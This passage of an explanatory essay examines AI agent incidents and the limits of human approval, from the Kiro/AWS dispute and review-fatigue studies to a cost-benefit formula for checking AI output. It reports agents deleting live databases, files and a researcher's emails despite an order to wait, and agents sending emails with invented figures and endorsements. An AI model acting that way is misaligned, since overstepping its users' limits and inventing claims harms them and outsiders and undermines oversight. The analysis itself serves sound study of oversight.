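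| Question | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use | A brief, "extremely limited" event affecting one service in one of 39 regions |
| What caused it? | Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error, because an engineer had broader permissions than expected |
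| Who approved it? | Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer, who didn't need a second person's approval | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
| Was there a second incident? | Yes, involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | Any claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

The Financial Times cited four people familiar with the December event. It isn't clear whether Amazon disputes the 13-hour figure or considers 13 hours brief. Amazon also says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption, which is plausible because the service is for looking at bills.

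Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro was involved, but calls it a coincidence. In both versions, access was too broad for the job. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the same system by hand, but that doesn't explain why the deletion happened. If the engineer didn't plan to delete anything, Kiro's choice was also part of the cause. The engineer's instructions would help settle this, but neither side has published them.

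After the event, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production. Companies often add a second reviewer after purely human mistakes, so The Decoder's argument that this requirement casts doubt on the claim of user error is weak. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon also gave people a larger role in the process in March 2026, after problems with its retail website.

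### Later claims and the missing failure rate

Developers have continued to report deletions, often with little evidence beyond their own word. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) describes a Reddit user's claim in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had wiped all 22 tables of a personal website's live database. The agent had reportedly given the live database to a tool that needed a disposable one. Backups restored part of the data. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* describes a September post, since deleted by its author, claiming that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds.

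These cases don't show how often agents delete things they shouldn't. They became public because someone posted about them or spoke to a reporter. Hardly anyone writes about an agent that updated a database without trouble, and a company that loses data may prefer to keep quiet. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but its statements include no figures. According to *Agents of Chaos*, a research paper on agents in realistic settings, there is still limited evidence about which failures emerge when agents run continuously and deal with real people.

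The cases are better evidence of how failures happen. In three of the five, the agent deleted a live system that it or its user had apparently mistaken for a spare copy. If that pattern is common, keeping test systems in a separate account with its own credentials would probably prevent more damage than a stronger warning in the agent's instructions.

### An agent in a researcher's mailbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026, she connected OpenClaw, an agent that can manage email and calendars, to her main inbox. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails anyway, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). She couldn't stop it from her phone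 and had to rush to the computer it was running on.

Yue had told the agent to wait for her approval, but that instruction existed only as a sentence in its working text. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so when a task produces too much, the software may replace the older parts with a shorter version, a process called compaction. Çıtak (2026) explains in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* that her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the instruction to wait was lost.

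She had tested the agent for weeks on a small inbox, where it behaved well. She later called moving it to her real inbox a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). Testing first was sensible, but the small inbox never produced enough text to cause the problem. A trial of the encryption edit in an empty cloud account has the same weakness.

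Yue wanted only suggestions, so the agent needed only permission to read her mail, which wouldn't have let it delete anything. Mail services don't always have a separate permission for each action. Microsoft's interface for Outlook, for example, has one permission for reading messages, another for creating, changing and deleting them, and a third for sending. An agent that may save a draft can therefore also delete messages, though it can't send any without the third permission.

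### Unsolicited emails from AI Village

AI Village is a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models pursue open-ended goals using their own computers and email accounts. On 25 December 2025, the goal was to carry out random acts of kindness. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, emailed Rob Pike, co-creator of the Go programming language, to thank him for his work. Willison (2025) recounts in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* that Pike was furious and said so publicly.

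According to AI Village's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents took the goal to mean "send hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers". After other programmers complained too, including Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, the agents began asking for consent first. Adam Binksmith, who directs the organisation behind the experiment, acknowledged that Pike had "a strong negative experience" but defended the value of watching how agents pursue open-ended goals, according to Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited Act of Kindness*.

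A thank-you note can be unwelcome even if it is accurate, but other emails from the project made false claims, as the payroll draft did with its invented recovery plan. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes outreach emails in which agents made up user numbers and endorsements. Claude models sent dozens of emails, some with invented claims. GPT-5 wrote only seven, with a similar pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote seven, and the project judged them all truthful. These counts are far too small to rank the models. In an ordinary office, the person sending the email would have had a chance to delete the invented numbers before anyone else saw them.

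### Undoing an email and undoing a deletion

A deleted database can be fully restored if a good copy exists. Grigorev's students found their homework where they had left it. Recovery doesn't undo the disruption while the data is missing, and PocketOS's customers still had to deal with people arriving for cars. Deleted emails can also be recovered, since mail services usually keep them in a trash folder for a while and the other person in the conversation often has a copy.

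A sent email is harder to undo, even though nothing has been lost. Gmail lets a sender cancel a message for up to 30 seconds, and Outlook can sometimes recall one from a colleague's inbox. Once someone has read the email, the sender can only send another. Suppose an agent had sent the executives the payroll email with the invented recovery plan. The manager could correct it an hour later, but by then an executive might have repeated the plan to the board. The executives would also learn from the correction that she hadn't read the first email.

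An agent can make its mistakes worse if it also writes the corrections. Willison (2026) discusses a later experiment in which an agent ordered goods from real suppliers. When the agent made a mistake, it often sent the suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. He argues that the people running such experiments should approve any action that affects outsiders. This seems right for ordinary business email as well, because the suppliers had no say in whether an agent wrote to them and had to spend time sorting out its mistakes.

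A company could give email the same kind of protection Railway gave its volumes by waiting an hour before sending any message an agent writes. That would be long enough to catch an invented recovery plan, provided somebody reads the queued messages.

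## How well human approval works

Holding an email for an hour gives a reviewer time to read it, but she also has to see what her approval will set off, understand it and be free to refuse. The company's records will show that a person approved the action even if one of these conditions isn't met.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the engineer's agent has made the encryption edit and saved the Terraform plan to a file. It then asks his permission to run this command:

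```
terraform apply change.tfplan
```

A request to approve a command that applies a saved Terraform plan doesn't show what the command will change. Depending on the plan, the command could add a label to a server or delete the orders database, so the engineer has to open the plan to judge it. The approval request is also the engineer's last chance to object, because Terraform doesn't ask for a "yes" when it applies a saved plan.

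| The reviewer has to | Payroll email | Encryption edit |
|---|---|---|
| See the real effect | The final text, the attachments and the full list of recipients | The plan as well as the command |
| Understand it | She knows whether the supplier agreed to a recovery plan | He knows that replacing the database loses the orders |
| Have time | She isn't reading it on the way into a meeting | It isn't one of fifty requests that day |
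| Be able to refuse | The email stays in her drafts if she says no | The command doesn't run, and he can afford the delay |

The last row is easy to overlook. In theory, a junior engineer can always click "no", but she'll want a very good reason if her manager counts finished changes and the release is due at five. Refusing also has to stop the action. When an agent was deleting Summer Yue's email, the instructions she sent from her phone didn't stop it.

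Getting reviewers to understand what they approve is probably the hardest part. David Loker, a vice president at CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, described to Nolan generated code that looked valid but rested on wrong assumptions about the company's system. It would have crashed the live database, but it might have passed a quick review. A reviewer could have seen every line and still approved it without realizing the assumptions were wrong.

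### What earlier research found

Psychologists studied this problem in control rooms and cockpits long before language models existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate whatever a machine can do and leave a person to watch it and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching something that rarely goes wrong. She cited research showing that when little happens on a display, even a motivated person can't watch it closely for more than about half an hour.

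Reviewers also get less practice doing the work. An engineer who approves plans every day but hasn't written Terraform for a year may have forgotten why "forces replacement" should worry him.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later experiments. People monitored automated systems less closely when they had other work to do at the same time. This affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't eliminate it. Automation bias led to errors of omission, when people missed a problem because the machine hadn't reported it, and errors of commission, when they followed its bad advice. Training and instructions didn't prevent this bias, which affected teams as well as individuals.

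If these findings apply to AI drafts, telling staff to "check carefully" won't achieve much. They may not fully apply, because many of the experiments used alarms and decision aids in simulated flying or process control, and a manager reading about her own project knows more about the right answer than someone watching a gauge. But doctors missed planted errors in the simulation with drafted replies, which suggests that knowing the subject isn't enough to catch mistakes reliably.

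Confidence may also affect how carefully people check AI's work. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 times they had used generative AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. Participants judged their own thinking, and some may have trusted AI most on easy tasks that needed little thought, so the survey can't show that confidence causes people to check less.

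Less experienced developers seem to rate AI more highly relative to themselves. In a 2026 JetBrains survey, 60% of developers with one or two years' experience thought AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026). The beginners could well be right about their own code, but someone who thinks the assistant is the better programmer is in a poor position to overrule it.

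### Approval by habit

Approval by habit means accepting a request because the earlier ones were fine, without judging the new one. Coding agents encourage this by asking for approval so often. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before running commands or changing files. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

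Researchers can't tell from an approval rate whether users read the requests unless they also know which requests were dangerous. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without thinking. But if one request in 500 is harmful, a reviewer who refused all the harmful requests and no others would approve 99.8%. Users who refused 3% were refusing fifteen times as many requests as that reviewer would, perhaps because they wanted the work done differently.

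Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research firm running the study recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

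Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more earlier requests.

Real users probably catch more dangerous commands than the testers did. The testers had no project of their own to lose, while an engineer who sees a command that would delete his company's database has a strong reason to stop it. The fall from 17% to 5% fits with testers approving requests out of habit, although people who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach fifty requests. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most requests with its own automatic check, so it had an interest in the human reviewers doing badly. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss more than half.

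Some evidence suggests that people approve harmful actions outside experiments too. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged as suspicious. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. A model graded the sessions, and because all of them had been flagged, 6.3% is far too high an estimate for ordinary use.

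Users behaved very differently when Claude showed them a plan before starting work, rejecting 39% of plans. Many of them probably preferred another approach, so this figure doesn't measure how many bad plans they caught. Still, it suggests that people read plans and form opinions about them. Plans come up less often than commands and describe the work in terms users care about.

Many users also set the tool to skip permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off, which leaves even a careful engineer no approval step at which to check commands.

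Experienced users are more willing to let the agent run. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026) reports on a February 2026 Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%.

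These users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. According to The Greek Courier's text of the study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code started out asking for approval of each action, so some of the change may just be people adjusting that setting to suit themselves once they knew the product. Watching can work for a long job that goes slowly off course, but it's little use against a single fast command, like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

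### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose one request in 500 is harmful and the engineer handles 50 a day. A harmful request then arrives every ten working days on average (500 ÷ 50), but not on a regular schedule. The chance that a month of 20 working days contains none is (499/500)^1000, or about 13.5%. In such a month, he would read a thousand requests and find nothing harmful, which would encourage him to stop reading them.

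In a year of 230 working days he would receive 11,500 requests, about 23 of them harmful. If he caught the same share as Anthropic's testers, he would stop three and approve twenty.

He could read every request carefully. At 30 seconds each, that would take him 25 minutes a day, or a little over four hours for each harmful request that arrives. This is worth the time if it prevents six months of lost orders, but absurd if it only prevents an overwritten scratch file. He has to spend the 30 seconds in both cases, because he can't tell how serious the harm would be until he has read the request.

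Showing him fewer requests would help. Suppose a program lets routine requests through and passes on only two a day, including all the harmful ones. Over ten days he would see twenty requests instead of 500, one of them harmful, and could spend about twelve minutes on each in the same four hours. But this depends on the program catching every harmful request, because nobody will look at the ones it lets through.

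The rate of one in 500 is an assumption, and the real rate will depend on the agent, the job and what the agent's credentials allow. The general pattern holds for any low rate. The pattern also helps to explain why Anthropic, after reporting such poor results for human reviewers, still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, since a person who gets one such request a week may well read it.

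### What developers say they check

Many developers don't check all the AI-generated code they use, even though few fully trust it. Sonar, which sells code review software, found that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, while 48% always check it before committing it to the project's history. The survey covered more than 1,100 developers worldwide who had used AI at work in the previous year, according to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026).

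If 52% of developers don't always check AI code and at most 4% fully trust it, then at least 48% neither fully trust it nor always check it. So a developer who says she doesn't trust the output blindly may still not have checked the file she is about to deploy.

Nearly half of the developers in the survey don't *always* check AI code, but 95% of the whole sample spend some time reviewing or correcting AI output. The survey therefore doesn't support the headline of ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’*, which claims that nearly half of developers don't check AI code. A developer might reasonably skip the check for a throwaway script but not for the payroll system. Colleagues and automatic tests may also examine the code after she commits it.

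The headline also attributes skipped reviews to the extra effort of reviewing AI code. In the survey, 38% said AI code takes more work to review than a colleague's. That is a plausible reason for skipping review, but it was a separate answer. The survey also found that 61% agreed AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. Sonar has a product to sell to people with this problem, but few developers would falsely admit to skipping checks, so the true share who always check may be even lower than 48%.

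JetBrains also found that AI creates reviewing work. In its survey, 58% of developers said they had to spend more time reviewing AI-generated code or other output, and 42% spent more time correcting or rewriting it. An older survey, from July 2025 by the cloud company Fastly, suggests that this work takes up more of senior developers' time. Nearly 30% of them said that fixing AI output used up most of the time they had saved, compared with 17% of juniors, as Nolan reports. The more likely explanation is that seniors notice more of what is wrong with the code, though they may instead be getting worse code.

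In 2025, Stack Overflow found that 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. According to ITmedia, 78.7% of respondents to its 2026 survey consider it important or very important that the AI names its sources when they judge AI-generated code or technical answers.

Prashanth Chandrasekar, Stack Overflow's chief executive, says in TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* that developers' skepticism "now acts as a critical safeguard". But skepticism protects a database only when it leads someone to open the plan. The Sonar figures give good reason to doubt his claim, which is also convenient for him because he runs a site built on answers from human programmers.

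### When changes outnumber reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on one company's records rather than on what people say in surveys about their checking. The unnamed company sells customer-support software and employs several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it into the main version.

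The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer opened 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Reviewers had to deal with all of these pull requests, though AI did not cause the whole increase. The researchers' more cautious estimate is that AI had raised the number by a factor of 1.46 at that point.

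| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by people without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

Total volume grew 3.1 times because the company also had more active developers, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. Combining the volume with the percentages suggests that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39), so people did more detailed reviewing in total. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11).

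A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may have read every line and found nothing to say. But the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while her silent approvals roughly doubled. Either the extra changes needed no comments or she had no more attention to give. He et al. favour the second explanation, and the wait for reviews with comments did get longer.

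Reviewers don't seem to have been softer on AI code. The researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Those the company had labelled as written by AI were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. The problem was mostly volume, and reminding reviewers to be more suspicious of AI wouldn't have fixed it.

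### What flat revert rates show

The company's usual quality measures hardly changed. Developers merged roughly the same share of pull requests as before, and the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly.

This result is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If reviewers had started approving many changes that broke the product, their colleagues would have had to undo many of them, and those reversals would appear in the records. It is also possible that many of the missing human reviews would have found nothing important. Companies have never had time to examine every small change in depth.

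A revert rate counts only the mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo. Suppose a developer merges a change that opens an online shop's orders database to the public internet. The shop still works, so nobody reverts the change, and it looks like a success until an auditor or an attacker finds it. If people read less of the code, they may notice fewer faults, which would keep the revert rate low even though the faults remain.

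Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. At this company, heavier AI use went with 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests per developer, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. They did find that in the one or two weeks after an AI-labelled change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same codebase. This is mildly reassuring, but the check misses fixes by other developers and faults that took longer to appear.

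The merge rate is even weaker evidence. Towards the end of the study, the company began approving some changes automatically after an AI review, so later merges aren't directly comparable with those from 2024. For deployment scripts, even a prompt revert may be too late, because undoing the encryption edit doesn't recover the lost orders.

### Reviews at other companies and in open source

One company with a public target and unlimited AI budgets may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI had a formal review by someone other than the author, the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so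 a fairly small number of very active people may have caused most of it.

Human review was least common for contributors the paper calls fleet operators, who apparently run many agents at once. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these contributors' pull requests, or about 40% in projects that stayed active throughout. The rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole difference. Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell.

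*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, where volunteers often do the reviewing, most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members, the reverse of the pattern for work without AI. This is worrying unless newcomers were mostly submitting trivial fixes, because a newcomer's change ought to get more attention.

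Fast approval isn't a reliable sign of careless review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from coding agents merged faster on average than those from people, but for four of the five agents studied, they also drew more comments. The agents' changes may have merged faster because they were smaller and more focused. Reviews were slower in the study by He and colleagues, but that study compared changes of similar size by the same person.

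### Amazon's retail outages

Amazon's retail business had several outages in early 2026, and the reports about them include a proposal for more human approval. In early March, customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their account details. More than 22,000 people reported problems to Downdetector, which tracks outages. Amazon attributed the problems to "a software code deployment", according to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘Proceed with caution’*.

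On 10 March, Amazon held a meeting about several such incidents. Internal documents seen by the Financial Times described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected many systems or customers, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the newspaper, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of e-commerce services, wrote in an email that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes.

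Amazon disputes most of what people concluded from this. It says the meeting was a regular weekly review, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. It also denies that junior and mid-level engineers need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. AWS was not involved.

The statements about AI contradict each other less than they seem to. An incident can involve AI without any AI-written code if, say, an engineer asks an assistant how to change a setting, gets a wrong answer and makes the change by hand. But Amazon has gone further and said that the cause of the one AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI". It blames a user error that its systems allowed to spread too widely. Nolan reports that, according to CNBC, someone deleted the reference to AI from the document before the meeting. That person may have been correcting a mistake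 or trying to avoid embarrassment.

The conflict over the sign-off rule is harder to resolve. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, or the rule may have covered only some teams. The reports are good evidence that senior people at Amazon were considering more human approval, but not that the retail business now requires it. AWS, a separate part of the company, did make peer review mandatory for production access after the Cost Explorer interruption.

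Requiring a senior engineer's approval could help, since experienced engineers are more likely to understand what a change will do. But they would also get more review requests, and they already have little time. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much "that essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". One engineer's account can't show how common this is across Amazon, but if it is even partly right, requiring a second approval for each change could just add another quick approval.

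### Why two reviewers may not be much better than one

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of errors. It's tempting to multiply 0.3 by 0.3 and conclude that only 9% will get past both. This is correct only if their misses are independent, meaning that an error the first reviewer missed is no harder than average for the second. The general rule is:

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses an error the first has missed

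In practice, some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Imagine 100 errors in infrastructure code, 80 of them visible in the file and 20 visible only in the Terraform plan, like the deletion of the orders database. Both reviewers read only the file. Each misses 12 of the 80 visible errors (15%) and 18 of the other 20 (90%), for a total of 30.

| Where the error is visible | Number of errors | Missed by each reviewer | Missed by both |
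|---|---|---|---|
| In the file | 80 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Only in the plan | 20 | 18 | 16.2 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 18 |

Together they miss 18% of the errors, twice the 9% you get by multiplying their individual miss rates. They miss the same errors because they're looking at the same file, even if they never talk to each other or copy each other's decisions. For two reviewers who each miss 30%, the share that both miss is 0.09 + 0.21*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their misses. It rises from 9% when there is no correlation to 30% when they miss exactly the same errors and the second reviewer catches nothing new.

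The real figure could be worse, because having a second reviewer can make both less careful. If each assumes the other will catch anything serious, both may read faster. If each then missed 45% of errors instead of 30%, about 20% would get past both, even if their misses were uncorrelated. A reviewer who sees that a respected colleague has already approved the change may also look less hard for reasons to reject it.

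As with a reviewing model, it helps to give the second reviewer the plan as well as the file. If she misses 10% of the errors that aren't visible in the file, 3.6 of the 100 errors will get past both reviewers. She should also make her decision before she sees the first reviewer's. The same approach works for email. A colleague who only reads the payroll draft may find the recovery plan as believable as the manager did, but if he rings the supplier, he'll learn that the plan doesn't exist.

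## When relying on the assistant is justified, and who answers for the result

A colleague who spends ten minutes calling the supplier to check the payroll email probably uses more time than the manager saved by having an assistant draft it. The call may still be worth making, since it would stop a false promise from reaching the executives, but nobody could call about every email. People disagree about how much checking makes it reasonable to rely on an assistant, and about whether a person should do the checking.

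### The case for a competent checker

Suppliers and professional bodies mostly say that using an assistant is fine if a competent person checks the output. OpenAI's *Responsible use of ChatGPT at work* (2025) tells users to keep a human in the loop for important work and to check critical facts against trusted sources. The American Bar Association took a similar view in Formal Opinion 512 (2024).

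They treat AI like any other help. Executives signed letters drafted by secretaries long before ChatGPT, and partners in law firms sign documents written by juniors. Hardly anyone objects, so long as the person who signs knows the subject and reads the text. This rule also works for any tool, so nobody has to rewrite it when a better model comes out.

But checking an assistant's work differs from checking a junior's. A junior can usually remember where she looked up a figure, and she could lose her job for inventing one. An assistant's explanation may be no more reliable than the "confession" at PocketOS. An assistant can also produce fifty drafts a day, while a junior might hand over two. Competence alone wasn't enough for the doctors who missed planted errors. Supporters of the rule can say that those doctors weren't checking properly, but then the rule depends on a standard of checking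 that many workplaces don't give people time to meet.

### The reviewer who takes the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators thought a valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but this meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. An engineer who approves `terraform apply change.tfplan` without opening the plan has the same problem, because he sees the command but not what it will change.

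In an Observer column on his blog Memex, John Naughton applies the idea to the safety driver of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but they didn't charge Uber.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 of these policies and concluded that people can't do the oversight they require. He argues that the policies create a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors avoid accountability. According to Hindi's *Green* (2025), he told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. An employer who buys an assistant and tells staff to check everything it produces, without giving them extra time, creates the same problem.

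Green would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. An employer could get some of that evidence by testing its reviewers with planted errors.

Sometimes, though, the reviewer is at fault. Investigators found that the Uber driver had been looking at her phone. If nobody could be blamed for approving a plan that ends with "1 to destroy", fewer people would read to the end. Green also studied government decisions about people's lives, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, where the right answer is often uncertain, whereas the payroll manager knows whether she agreed a recovery plan.

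The Copilot experiment suggests that checking doesn't always use up the time saved. Elish and Green's argument is therefore strongest where reviewers have many requests and little information, as when a coding agent asks for approval all day.

### Messages people should write themselves

Peter Cardon, who helped run the survey on supervisors' AI-written congratulations, thinks managers should write performance reviews and other personal messages themselves. The case for this holds even if no one finds out that AI wrote the message. Someone who sends an apology implies that she has thought about the person she wronged. If she only typed a one-line prompt and sent the result, that implication is false even if every sentence in the message is true, so a fact-check would not catch it.

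In February 2023, officials at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed students about a mass shooting at Michigan State University. They disclosed in a note at the end that they had used ChatGPT to write the email. Students were angry, and a dean apologised for poor judgement. Students mainly objected to officials using a machine to express their sympathy, so a more accurate draft wouldn't have helped.

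On the other hand, people have long sent condolence cards with words written by strangers, and few recipients mind. Someone who finds writing hard may spend half an hour looking for the right words with an assistant, and think about the recipient far more than a colleague who quickly writes "sorry for your loss". This is a good argument against a ban, and it supports a narrower rule that senders should work out what they want to say before asking for help saying it.

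### Automatic checks for routine work

With Claude Code, Anthropic has moved most routine review from people to software and advises keeping human review for high-stakes changes. The main argument is that a person can't stay attentive indefinitely, while a program applies the same rule to every request.

The weak point is sorting the actions, because somebody has to decide which ones are irreversible and a program then has to identify them. The encryption edit is one line long and improves a security setting, so a program that sorted changes by size or subject might well let it through. Email is even harder to sort. A message is irreversible once someone has read it, so a strict version of the rule would send every email back to a person.

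The sorting should be more reliable if it uses facts that a program can read directly, such as the word "delete" in a Terraform plan or an email address outside the company. If it does, this is probably the best of the four approaches for infrastructure. It helps less with the payroll email, because somebody still has to ask the supplier about the plan.

### The trade-off in minutes

A simple formula shows what the disagreement depends on:

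net benefit = S − R − p(1 − d)L

S is the time the assistant saves before anyone checks its work, and R is the time spent on review. p is the chance that the output contains a serious error, d is the share of such errors that the review catches, and L is the loss if one gets through. The reviewer misses a share 1 − d of these errors, so the average loss per job is p(1 − d)L.

All the figures in the table are invented. S, R, L and the results are in minutes.

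| Job | S | R | p | d | L | Average loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 8 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 60 | 0.6 | +5.4 |
| Database change | 60 | 15 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 20,000 | 80 | −35 |
| The same, with better review | 60 | 15 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 20,000 | 20 | +25 |
| The same, with protected backups | 60 | 15 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 2,000 | 8 | +37 |

The database change saves 45 minutes after review and has a lower error rate than the email, but it still loses more time on average than it saves. An error gets through once in 250 changes (0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004) and wastes 20,000 minutes, about eight weeks of one person's work, so the average loss is 80 minutes per change. To break even, the reviewer would have to catch about 89% of errors. In this example, protecting the backups helps slightly more than making the reviewer much better at catching errors, and it doesn't depend on her staying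 alert.

On the same figures, a review can be well worth doing even when using the assistant isn't. Without any review, the database change would have a net benefit of 60 − 0.02 × 20,000, or −340 minutes. Fifteen minutes of checking improves this by 305 minutes but still leaves a loss of 35 minutes. For the email, a two-minute review raises the net benefit only from 5.0 to 5.4 minutes, so it is barely worth doing.

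Defenders of competent checking assume that d is high. Green doubts that it is, and Elish adds that the reviewer may take the blame for L. Anthropic's approach reduces R for routine requests, so that people have more time for the few with a large L. Cardon's objection doesn't fit the formula well, because an apology generated from a one-line prompt can be a bad idea even if p is zero.

An engineer is unlikely to learn from experience that he is making a bad bet. Suppose he makes 100 of these database changes with d at 0.8. The chance that none goes wrong is 0.996^100, or about 67%. If none did, he would have saved 75 hours and would have good reason to think the method was safe.

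### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that work done without AI has no errors, but people make mistakes too. If the engineer working by hand would let the same kind of error through once in 500 changes, he would lose an average of 40 minutes per change. Counting that loss, using the assistant in the second row saves 5 minutes per change instead of losing 35. Any estimate of p should therefore be compared with the error rate of the person who would otherwise do the work.

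It also treats each job separately, so it leaves out the gradual loss of skill. In 2009 the autopilot on Air France flight 447 disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew lost control of the plane. Investigators noted that the pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. An engineer who stops writing Terraform faces a much milder version of this problem. If his ability to catch errors slips from 95% to 80%, the result for the database change falls from +25 to −35, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

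Nobody knows p or d very precisely, and using averages can hide part of the risk. Suppose half the changes are routine, with p at 0.01 and d at 0.95, and the other half are unusual, with p at 0.03 and d at 0.65. The averages are still 0.02 and 0.8, as in the second row. But the average loss rises from 80 to 110 minutes, and the net benefit falls to −65, because the errors are concentrated in the changes where the reviewer is worst at finding them. This pattern is likely in practice, since a change that is hard for the model may also be hard for the reviewer.

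The biggest omission is probably who bears the loss. Suppose the manager loses only 10 of the 60 minutes when a bad email gets through, and the executives lose the rest. Sending the draft unread is then worth 7.5 minutes to her, while checking it is worth 5.9. For the company as a whole, checking is slightly better. The gap between individual and overall benefit is much larger when the loss falls on outsiders, such as the people who arrived to collect cars when PocketOS had no bookings. Because the person who saves the time often doesn't bear the loss from a mistake, it makes sense for employers, regulators and professions to set rules about checking.

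### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

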